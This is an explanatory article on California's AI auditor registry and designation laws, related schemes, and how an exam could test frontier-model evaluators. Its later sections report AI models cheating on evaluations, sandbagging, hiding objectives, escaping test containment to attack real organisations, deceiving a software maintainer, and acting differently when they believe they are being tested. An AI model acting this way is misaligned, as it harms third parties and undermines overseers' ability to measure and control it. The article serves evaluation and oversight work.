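On 9 September 2026, California's governor approved two laws for recognising people and organisations that check AI systems, and neither requires them to pass a test. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 creates a voluntary designation for auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks. The main schemes elsewhere rely on qualifications, experience or written exams, and none of them measures how well somebody can evaluate a frontier model.

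### A registry that auditors must join

AB 1405 requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the final text in *AB 1405* (2026), a page in the news organisation CalMatters' database of bills.

A covered audit is one that assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An outsider who checks that compliance would therefore probably need to register, but a researcher who measures a model's hacking ability for an academic paper probably would not. The requirement is less clear when a framework commits the developer to outside testing, because the evaluator who runs the tests could be either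 assessing one of the developer's controls or part of that control. The agency may adopt regulations, which could settle the question.

Applicants must supply their business name and contact details, the California laws they audit against, any relevant certifications or accreditations, and a description of their services in up to 500 words. They must also file a standard operating procedure that refers to any standards they apply and explains the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods. They may redact trade secrets.

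The operating procedure is the closest thing to evidence of competence, but its value depends on what the auditor chooses to claim. If she claims that her tests detect 90% of dangerous abilities, she has to explain where the figure comes from, but she does not have to make such a claim. The Act does not require anyone to hold a certificate, sit an exam or submit a past audit, and it does not tell the agency to assess applicants' skill before registering them. The agency must publish a notice that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement by the state.

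AB 1405 does require a registered auditor to assign people who collectively have the knowledge and skills to do the audit, including any specialist expertise it needs. This collective standard suits frontier-model evaluation, which often needs a team. But auditors decide whether their own teams are good enough, and the agency may investigate only after somebody reports a violation.

An auditor might test a model without the software tools it needs and report that the model poses little danger. The developer would have no reason to complain. An employee of the auditor might notice the mistake, and the Act protects employees from retaliation if they report violations. Otherwise the error may never be discovered. If the agency does find a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry after giving written notice and a chance to correct the violation, and refer the case to the Attorney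 General.

The agency has the power to tighten the scheme later by adopting further professional standards, including standards of competence. For now, AB 1405 requires auditors to register, as in Friedman's example of taxi drivers, and to follow rules of conduct.

### Rules for the audit itself

Some of those rules may help clients more than registration does. Each audit report must describe its limitations, including any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. An evaluator who had three days with a restricted version of a model would have to say so. This could make her reports more useful even if she is no more skilled than before, although the Act requires her to give the report only to the audited company and not to the public.

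Auditors must also follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". There may be several standards for the safety of conventional software, but there are far fewer for drawing out a frontier model's full abilities. The rule may therefore have little effect at first on the work that matters most.

The rules on independence are more concrete. Auditors may not audit their own work, negotiate for a job with the audited company during the audit, or have an interest in the company that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone to the audit who worked for the company on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. The rules allow reasonable payment for the audit, so the hope of repeat work may still encourage leniency.

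Licensed accountants must still register under AB 1405, but they count as meeting its rules on independence and competence if they follow their profession's own standards, and complaints about them go to the California Board of Accountancy. The profession's standards require accountants to be competent for the work, but a CPA licence is not itself evidence of that competence, because someone can pass an accounting exam without ever having tested an AI model.

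The agency estimated that running the registry would cost $5–10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, but legislative staff still used it in August 2026. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $50,000–100,000 a year. The agency may charge less and use other state money, but without a subsidy the fee could keep out small non-profit evaluators, however good they are.

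### A designation that auditors may seek

SB 813 is closer to a voluntary licence. An AI auditor can apply to the Government Operations Agency to become an "independent verification organization", but can keep working without the title. Developers do not have to hire a designated organisation, or have any audit, to release a model in California. From 2029, a designated organisation would also have to register under AB 1405 before conducting a covered audit.

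The agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide what applicants must show. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a page on a commercial bill-tracking service, an application must include:

- qualifications that demonstrate the applicant's competence
- information that addresses the agency's criteria
- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods the applicant proposes to use
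- any documents the agency needs to check the application.

SB 813 requires the agency, when it writes the criteria, to consider at least whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable measures and methods. The agency must also consider whether the applicant employs people with "sufficient technical expertise", manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The bill does not define sufficient expertise, so one agency might accept a doctorate in machine learning while another might ask for five published evaluations.

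The agency will judge applications itself, and SB 813 allows it to require a test but does not oblige it to. Officials could, for example, ask each applicant to examine a model with known flaws and use the result to help judge whether it meets the criteria. They could also rely entirely on CVs and written plans, but then an organisation that describes evaluations well might do as well as one that is better at running them.

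The working groups that will advise on the criteria must include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know a great deal about testing models, but their employers may later choose and pay the organisations that meet the criteria. The engineers may therefore favour methods that are cheap or unlikely to delay a release. The safety experts could resist this, and the competing companies may not agree on what they want.

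Designated organisations may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the companies they assess, as long as it does not depend on the result. They must submit an annual report that summarises their standards and methods and describes any changes in their funding, governance and application details. They do not have to report how many flaws they found, or whether other evaluators later found flaws they had missed. Without such records, the agency will struggle to tell whether designated organisations do better work than others. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation that take account of conduct casting doubt on an organisation's competence, but it may have little evidence on which to act.

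AB 1405 makes clear that the state does not endorse registered auditors, while SB 813's disclaimer covers only AI systems and models. SB 813's title is also meant to show that an organisation has "demonstrated expertise". Clients can reasonably read the title as the state's opinion of the organisation, so weak criteria would matter more under SB 813.

### The argument over whether it is too early

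Business groups opposed both laws. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations, a coalition including the California Chamber of Commerce argued in 2025 that AB 1405 was premature because California was imposing audits before comprehensive standards or qualified auditors existed. The coalition also said that inconsistent audits could damage trust in AI and in auditing.

The first part of this objection was overstated, because AB 1405 regulates auditors and does not require any company to have an audit. Legislative staff noted in August 2026 that California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent AI audits. The complaint about standards is stronger, because the rules on independence and competence that legislators later added still do not specify what a good audit of an AI model involves. The Chamber remained opposed after those additions.

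In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the Chamber and three technology trade associations also asked for auditors to have "appropriate certification confirming their credentials" and to face consequences for misconduct or negligence. They therefore objected to AB 1405 partly because it requires too little of auditors. But they also described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent", and it is hard to see who could certify its members. If a legislature waited for established certificates before requiring audits, it might wait a long time, since few people will train for audits that nobody requires.

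Supporters want to build the supply of auditors first. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, compares AI audits to financial audits, which make capital markets more transparent and less risky. The comparison is a reasonable argument for independent checks but a weaker one for the registry. Financial auditors apply detailed accounting rules, and the public accountants among them have had to pass an exam. An AI auditor can join California's registry without passing an exam or having comparable rules to apply.

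Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, argues that companies with no experience of buying audits would be able to find auditors and compare their qualifications in one place, according to CalMatters. This sorting effect would depend on the entries revealing which auditors are good. A weak auditor can write 500 impressive words about her services almost as easily as a strong one. The operating procedures could reveal more, but a company that has never bought an audit may not be able to judge them.

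Other supporters expect less from the first version. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy described an early draft's requirements as "very basic" and a starting point for later safeguards. Anthropic, an AI developer, called the registry a simple but important step towards a supply of qualified auditors.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, made the most detailed criticism of SB 813. Its letter *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), sent two weeks before the governor signed the law, points out that the bill does not require applicants to have minimum experience, a record of similar work, accreditation or independent validation of their methods. The final text does not require these either, although the agency could add them when it writes the criteria.

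The Business Software Alliance warns that a state designation can give an organisation credibility with customers, courts and the public, whether or not the state has checked it rigorously. The website seals that Edelman studied are a precedent for this worry, although California's agency may turn out to be much stricter than the company that issued them.

Independent validation would give better evidence of the quality of an organisation's methods than the other missing requirements. A minimum-experience requirement would be easier to check, but it could exclude a capable new organisation and admit one that has done poor work for years. The association would prefer California to rely on national and international accreditation, which would avoid a different set of rules in each state. But an accreditation body needs to know what a sound frontier-model evaluation looks like before it can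 recognise anyone for doing one.

The association also doubts that SB 813 will stay voluntary in practice. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence, so developers may buy audits to protect themselves in court. The association wanted the law to state that not having an audit cannot by itself establish negligence, but legislators did not add this. This demand would give auditors more work, but from clients who mainly want evidence for court.

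### Other American rules

Illinois went further than California in requiring audits. Its legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, and the governor had signalled that he would sign it. The bill requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent third party every year to check whether they comply with it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

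The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and gets access to all reasonably necessary material. The audit report must name the participants, describe the methods and any conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer publishes a summary, and the Attorney General can see the full report. The committee's account includes no requirement for an exam, certificate or minimum experience. The signature makes someone answerable for a bad audit, which may encourage care, but a careful auditor can still lack the skill to notice a problem.

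SB 315 is mainly about compliance, so an auditor could correctly report that a developer followed its safety framework even if the framework relied on poor tests. Checking the tests takes the skills of a frontier-model evaluator, and under the bill the developer decides whether the people it hires have those skills.

A 2021 New York City law requires audits of automated hiring tools. These audits compare how a tool treats applicants of different sexes and ethnic groups, which is far simpler than looking for dangerous abilities. Under the city's rules, an independent auditor must be impartial but does not need a credential. Several firms now sell these audits. Staff of the Assembly committee cited the firms in 2025 as evidence that a legal requirement can create a supply of auditors, but the firms' existence does not show that their audits are good.

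A compulsory licence is also under discussion in Washington. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license independent verification organisations and discipline those that broke the rules. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed organisation to verify their compliance and assess their risk management. The draft leaves the Center to set the qualifications for a licence, so it is too early to say whether they would include a test.

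Anthropic has suggested that governments explore a licensing system for evaluators too. Its 2026 policy framework would require developers of advanced AI to engage at least one qualified evaluator, who would read the developer's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models and publish a review. The framework defines independence and access precisely but leaves the standards for evaluators to be developed. It also proposes public or pooled funding so evaluators would not depend on any one developer.

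More rules are likely. Ohio and Connecticut have considered their own schemes, and Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit", according to MLex (2026).

### The EU's code and the UK's roadmap

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific about who counts as a qualified evaluator. Signing it is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models may pose systemic risks promise to test the models themselves and to have independent outside evaluators test them too.

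An evaluator is adequately qualified under the code if it has significant expertise in the risk in question, has skill and experience in evaluating models, protects information properly and agrees to keep commercial secrets. The code's examples of suitable backgrounds for members of evaluation teams include a doctorate, three years of relevant work, and having developed a widely used evaluation method. In ISO's terms, most of these are qualifications rather than competence. Having developed a widely used method is better evidence of competence, but few people have done so, and it may be weak evidence of how well they would run somebody else's test.

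The developer initially judges whether an evaluator is qualified. It can go without one if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be acceptable, or if it searched early and could not appoint anyone suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a demanding definition of "qualified" could then lead to fewer outside evaluations.

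The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes professional certification or registration of individuals as a promising way to raise quality, but does not introduce a scheme. "Assurance" is the government's term for measuring and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, so it covers both auditing and evaluation. The government planned first to bring together a group of interested organisations to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills assurance requires.

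The government preferred a voluntary approach, as in cybersecurity. ISO requires a certification scheme to have written competence criteria. A skills framework could supply these, but someone would still have to work out how to assess candidates against them.

### Certificates that individuals can buy

Private bodies already certify individuals. ISACA launched a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit in 2025. Candidates needed an existing audit credential, such as ISACA's Certified Information Systems Auditor, and had to pass a multiple-choice exam. The exam covers AI governance and risks, how organisations run AI systems, and auditing tools and techniques.

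The entry condition is useful for some purposes. A bank that wants someone to check whether its staff document and monitor their AI systems has good reason to prefer an experienced auditor. But it would exclude many frontier-model evaluators, who usually come from machine learning or security research and have never needed an audit credential.

The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, offers a certificate for AI governance professionals. The multiple-choice exam requires no previous experience and covers the laws and frameworks that apply to AI and how an organisation should govern the systems it builds or uses. Someone who passes may be well placed to explain a developer's legal duties, but to earn the certificate she has not had to design a dangerous-capability test, get a model to attempt a task it would otherwise refuse, or decide whether thirty failed attempts are enough to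 rule out a threat.

Neither certificate claims to show that its holder can do those things, so it would be unfair to call the certificates failures. But a client or legislature may wrongly assume that they do show this. California's registry will list relevant certificates beside each auditor's name, and a reader could easily take "AI audit" to include testing frontier models.

Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' framework, which CalMatters reproduces in part, internal auditors should have a working knowledge of AI but need not know every technical aspect, and may have to bring in outside specialists. In a frontier-model evaluation, those specialists would do the central part of the work, and no certificate covers them.

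### Grading the audit instead of the auditor

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from audits of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checks that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Higher levels require deeper access to the company and rely less on trust. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

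Each level applies to an audit rather than an auditor, so the same team could carry out a first-level audit and later a second-level one without becoming more skilled. The levels can therefore show how much access an evaluator had, which a personal certificate cannot. A reader who sees "level one" knows that the report does not rule out deception.

Evaluators still need to be competent, whatever the level. A poor evaluator with full access to a company's models and records may still overlook a dangerous ability, and her access would make the audit look more reassuring than it should. Clients would need to know both how much access an auditor had and how likely she was to notice problems.

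The table covers schemes in force, enacted, passed or proposed by October 2026.

| Scheme | Person or organisation | Voluntary or compulsory | Evidence of competence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 registry | Either | Compulsory for covered audits from 2029 | Relevant certificates and a description of methods, with no test | May conduct covered audits, and can be removed for violations |
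| California SB 813 designation | Either, though aimed at organisations | Voluntary | Qualifications and proposed methods, judged by a state agency under criteria due by January 2028 | A state title, which no developer has to look for |
| Illinois SB 315, as passed by the legislature | Third party hired by the developer | Annual audit compulsory for large frontier developers | No specific credential, but audits must follow accepted standards | Developer publishes a summary of the findings |
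| Draft Great American AI Act | Organisation | Licence compulsory for the audits it requires | Qualifications that a federal centre would set | May audit large frontier developers, and can lose the licence |
| New York City hiring-tool audits | Either | Audit compulsory, no credential needed | None beyond impartiality | Employer may use the tool |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluator, usually an organisation | Voluntary for developers to sign | Expertise and experience, judged first by the developer | May carry out the outside evaluations that signatories promise |
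| UK assurance roadmap | Mainly individuals | Voluntary, with no certificate yet | A skills framework still to be developed | None yet |
| ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit | Person | Voluntary | Existing audit credential and a multiple-choice exam | A private title |
| IAPP's AI governance certificate | Person | Voluntary | Multiple-choice exam | A private title |
| AI Assurance Levels | Neither, as they grade audits | Voluntary proposal | Not assessed by the level itself | Readers learn how much confidence the audit can support |

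## What would a test of an evaluator's competence have to measure?

A useful test would measure how often an evaluator reaches the right conclusion about a model, and whether she can work without letting the model do harm. Organisers can mark her answers only if they already know the right conclusion, which nobody knows for real frontier models. They can solve this problem only partly, for example by planting a flaw in a model and asking evaluators to find it.

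### How certifiers justify an exam

Certifiers usually justify a professional exam in four steps. They analyse the job to identify which tasks matter and which skills those tasks need. They choose a sample of tasks that fits into an exam. They set a pass mark, often by asking experienced practitioners how many questions a barely competent candidate would get right. Finally, they check whether people with higher scores go on to do better work. Without this check, examiners may reward something that does not predict results. The National Board did this in maths when it rewarded teachers' commentaries on pupils' work.

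An evaluator's job is hard to analyse because she often has to invent the test as well as run it. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, describes a client that feared an AI system in its cars would distract drivers. No benchmark covered this risk, so her company had to devise a test. She says she has to help define what "good" means in every job. An exam that gives candidates a finished test to run would leave out this part of the work.

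The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessors need skill in elicitation and threat modelling, knowledge of the relevant field, sound statistics, good security and clear reporting. The table turns these into exam tasks. It also includes spotting faulty tasks and spotting cheating, which recent evaluations have shown to be important.

| Skill | Possible exam task | How the organiser would know the answer |
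|---|---|---|
| Threat knowledge | Decide which steps of an attack currently stop an amateur | Expert opinion, which may be wrong |
| Test design | Pick out the faulty tasks in a benchmark | Several experts have already checked each task |
| Elicitation | Get full performance from a model that is doing badly | The organiser hid the ability and can restore it |
| Statistics | Work out how uncertain a result is after repeated runs | Calculation |
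| Spotting cheating | Find the runs in which a model exploited the test | The organiser has already labelled the runs |
| Safe containment | Check a test environment before an agent starts work | The organiser left a connection open |
| Honest reporting | Write a conclusion based on incomplete evidence | The organiser knows what is missing, but must judge the wording |

If a certifier added these scores together, a candidate who did very well in statistics could pass despite leaving a dangerous agent connected to the internet. The certifier could avoid this by requiring a separate pass in containment. Colleagues can make up for an evaluator's weakness in most other skills, so reporting each score separately would also help whoever puts the team together.

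### From exam scores to better evaluations

Predictive validity, r, is the correlation between exam scores and later performance in the job. It is 0 if the exam tells clients nothing and 1 if it predicts performance perfectly. The benefit of choosing people who passed is

average performance gain = r × average standardised test score of those who pass.

A standardised score is the number of standard deviations by which someone beats the average candidate on the exam. The gain is the same measure for job performance. The formula works because, if performance rises in a straight line with exam score, each extra standard deviation on the exam goes with r standard deviations of better performance.

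The table shows the gain at different pass rates, assuming scores follow a bell curve. If half the candidates pass, the gain is 0.40 when r = 0.5 but only 0.08 when r = 0.1.

| Share who pass | Average score of those who pass | Gain if r = 0.5 | Gain if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0.27 |

Suppose candidates find 60% of serious flaws on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and half of them pass the exam. If the correlation (r) between exam scores and the share of flaws found is 0.5, those who pass would find 66% of flaws on average. If r is 0.1, they would find only about 61%. Making the weaker exam harder would not close the gap, because even its top 1% of candidates would find fewer flaws on average than the top half on the better exam.

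The formula describes a selection effect, so clients gain only if they give more work to the people who passed. Even then, they might gain less than the formula implies if the average candidate is worse than the evaluators they would otherwise have hired.

### Why nobody can calculate r yet

To calculate r, a researcher needs each evaluator's exam score and an independent measure of how good her later evaluations were. Exam scores are easy to collect, but nobody has a good way to measure the quality of frontier-model evaluations.

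If an evaluator reports that a model cannot help anyone carry out a serious cyber-attack, and no attack follows, she may still have missed a dangerous ability that the developer's safeguards blocked or that no criminal tried to use. Counting the flaws she found would not show how competent she is either, because one model may have more flaws than another. Asking the developer whether it was satisfied would favour lenient evaluators.

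An unreliable measure of performance makes an exam look worse than it is. The correlation that a researcher sees is roughly

observed r = true r × √reliability,

where reliability is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same evaluators' performance. If reliability is only 0.25, an exam with a true r of 0.5 will seem to have an r of 0.25. A biased measure can have the opposite effect. If the exam and the performance measure both reward familiarity with popular benchmarks, they may correlate strongly even though neither shows who can find a dangerous ability.

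Sample size is also a problem. A study would need about 30 evaluators to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and about 780 to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1. People who failed to get a voluntary licence could still work as evaluators, so researchers could at least include them.

### One model, three time horizons

Even experienced evaluators can get very different figures from the same test runs. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It estimated the model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a person would take to do a task that the model can complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

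The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it counted the attempts that involved cheating.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
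| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where the tasks are reliable |

None of these methods is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

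METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

An examiner therefore could not mark a candidate's evaluation of this model by comparing her figure with a correct one. The examiner could check whether she noticed the cheating, showed how much it affected the result and avoided presenting one figure as firm. METR did all three. But a candidate could learn to write good caveats without learning to spot cheating, so the exam would also need to include runs in which the examiner already knew where the cheating was.

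METR's post also shows why an exam in honest reporting cannot guarantee honest reports. An evaluator who reports honestly in an exam may later sign a contract that stops her from publishing what she found. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this and said it had not changed any conclusions because of the review.

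### Faults in the answer key

Coding benchmarks look like a good source of exam questions because a computer can mark the answers. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, models try to fix real faults in open-source software, and automated tests check the corrected code. Three experts independently reviewed each of the 500 problems before OpenAI released the set in August 2024.

Many of the problems were still faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. In one case, the tests required a function with a specific name that the instructions never mentioned, so they would reject a correct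 solution.

OpenAI also found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, presumably because developers had included them in the training data. It recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated process with a final human check classed 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, while a separate team of software engineers classed 249 that way. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

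An exam for evaluators could easily contain similar mistakes, since expert review failed to remove them from SWE-bench Verified. The best candidates might then lose marks for objecting to a faulty question. A certifier could instead use the audits to test whether candidates can spot faults, by giving them a mixture of sound and broken tasks on which the reviewers clearly agreed and asking which are broken.

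### Containment failures that others can see

An evaluator's ability to contain a model safely is easier to judge than most of their other skills, because a model that reaches real systems leaves evidence. Two sets of containment failures came to light in July 2026.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* says that in 10 of these runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

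AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable unless it went beyond the intended task. Nobody had set up dedicated live monitoring of the exercise. AISI's security team eventually noticed unusual traffic and contained the incident within about an hour.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a different mistake. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in July, when it reviewed 141,006 runs. It concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand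 and monitoring the runs as they happened could have helped.

An exam could recreate both situations with an imitation internet. The organiser could leave one connection open and see whether the candidate finds it before starting the agent. Later, the agent could begin attacking a system outside the exercise, and the organiser could time how long the candidate takes to notice and stop it. Another task might contain contradictory instructions for the candidate to correct.

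Accident records would be a poor substitute for a test of competence because accidents are rare. Six of the runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the three incidents. If every run carried that same independent risk, an equally careless evaluator would have about a 65% chance of completing 10,000 runs without an incident.

However, a candidate should not fail for every escape. Anthropic contrasts its own incidents with one in which OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability. An examiner can reasonably expect a candidate to find an open connection, but only to limit the damage from a vulnerability nobody knew about.

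### Games in which the organiser knows the answer

The closest thing evaluators have to a proficiency test is an auditing game, in which organisers plant a hidden trait in a model and ask people to find it without telling them what it is.

Marks and colleagues described a game of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). They had trained a model to pursue the goal of exploiting the system that rewarded it, and to conceal that goal. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams discovered it. This showed that such a search can succeed, but not how often. If the teams were a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

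Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, added innocent models to the game. A model sandbags when it conceals its true abilities during a test. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that did not. Models of either kind could have strange habits that might arouse suspicion. A second team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers.

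After 160 person-hours, the second team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It had missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three of the others. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would give 2.5 correct answers on average.

These results are more informative because the game included innocent models. If every model had been sandbagging, a team could have got full marks by accusing them all. Taylor and colleagues also set a sensible standard for winning. The team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any innocent model was, and it had to give clear evidence for its accusations.

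Specialists from AISI and two other organisations took part in the project, so a certifier that adopted this standard might fail nearly everybody. Such an exam would do little to distinguish better evaluators from worse ones. It might also be unrealistically hard, since the first team had trained its models to fool the second. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate how often sandbagging would go undetected.

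Five models would also be too few to test individual candidates. Suppose a strong evaluator classifies 80% of models correctly and a weak one 60%. If the pass mark is four out of five, about a quarter of strong evaluators will fail and a third of weak ones will pass. With 30 models and a pass mark of 22, these shares fall to about 13% and 9%. But each candidate would then need 960 hours, or about 24 working weeks, at the pace of the first round.

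### An AI agent plays the game

People cannot replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead, which they could run as often as they liked. They trained 56 models, four for each of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country's interests. Each of the four was trained with a different combination of methods. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time.

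The agent's success rate was 35.5% when it could only chat with the model, and 58.0% with the best tool. The difference was much larger for some behaviours. In one group of runs, the agent discovered a hidden bias against AI regulation once in 16 attempts by chatting, but 15 times with either of two better tools. An exam for people would therefore have to give every candidate the same tools, because otherwise a candidate from a well-equipped organisation might beat a more skilful one.

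Results also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. If a certifier changed how it trained the models between exams, the pass rate could fall by half even though candidates were no worse. Nobody knows which training method produces the best imitation of a dangerous frontier model.

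The agent sometimes had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. Summaries of one model's conversations described the model growing more enthusiastic as they went on, but the agent interpreted this as flattery. People may make similar mistakes, so an examiner should look at a candidate's reasoning as well as her answer. An exam should also allow fewer than ten guesses, since a client would have little use for a list of ten possible dangers that didn't identify the real one. Because each of the 56 models had a planted behaviour, the study did not measure false alarms.

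### When several institutes test the same model

In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI institutes led a joint trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent answers about a text it was given, and its performance in several languages.

Nobody had planted a flaw in the model, so a trial like this can show whether evaluators agree but not whether they are right. Suppose two evaluators each miss 40% of dangerous abilities. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same ability 16% of the time. If they use the same prompts and tasks, both could miss it nearly 40% of the time, and their agreement might reassure a client.

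Agreement between evaluators is still worth measuring. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026) suggest checking whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If two respected evaluators often disagree about the same model, no exam can predict both evaluators' conclusions very well. A joint test could trace their disagreement to a particular choice, such as whether to count cheating as failure.

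Joint tests would measure skill better if each evaluator worked alone and submitted her conclusions before discussing them. They would measure it better still if the organisers added a few models with planted flaws without saying which models these were. Evaluators who agreed about the ordinary models could then see whether they were also right about the ones with planted flaws.

### Unknown dangers and models that recognise tests

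Organisers can only plant flaws they have thought of, so an evaluator who is very good at finding hidden loyalties and flattery might still miss a new kind of danger. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, because narrow training leaves clear traces inside the model.

A candidate may also find a real flaw that the organisers did not plant. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, did not remove all the existing quirks of their starting model. An examiner who marked only against the list of planted behaviours would mark such a finding as wrong. Somebody would have to investigate unexpected answers, which would slow marking but might occasionally reveal something important.

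Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. In one of Anthropic's incidents, its Mythos 5 model was on the real internet. The model reasoned that publishing a malicious software package there would be a real attack if the internet was real, but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the system's date was 2026, and published the package.

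Organisers can imitate this problem by training a model to underperform unless a prompt contains a secret password, as Taylor and colleagues did. They can then give the model the password to confirm that it has the hidden ability. But a real model might rely on clues that its developers and evaluators have not noticed, such as the style of the questions.

An evaluator's report that she found nothing is especially hard to mark, because the model could have hidden its bad tendencies from both her and the examiner. METR warns that if future models show fewer bad tendencies, it may be because they have learned to avoid detection.

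### How quickly would the exam go out of date?

SWE-bench Pro gives a rough idea of how long practical exam tasks might remain useful. Frontier models' success rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI, though faults in the tasks make these figures less reliable. An elicitation task stops separating good candidates from weak ones once the model succeeds with almost any prompt, because the result no longer depends on how well the candidate draws out the model's ability.

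SWE-bench Verified lasted longer. OpenAI decided to stop using it 18 months after its release. Based on these two benchmarks, the practical part of an exam that used current models might stay useful for eight to 18 months. This estimate is rough because both benchmarks test coding. Secret tasks might last longer, but candidates might also share them online within weeks.

A certifier could keep the exam in use for longer by always using the same old model. Scores would then be easier to compare from year to year, but candidates would be learning to evaluate a model that nobody was worried about any more.

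Ideas about good practice can also go out of date. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved. A candidate taking an exam written for those earlier models might have earned full marks for the arrangement that later went wrong. Good practice in statistics and clear reporting should change much more slowly, so a certifier could keep those parts of the exam for several years and replace the practical tasks at least once a year.

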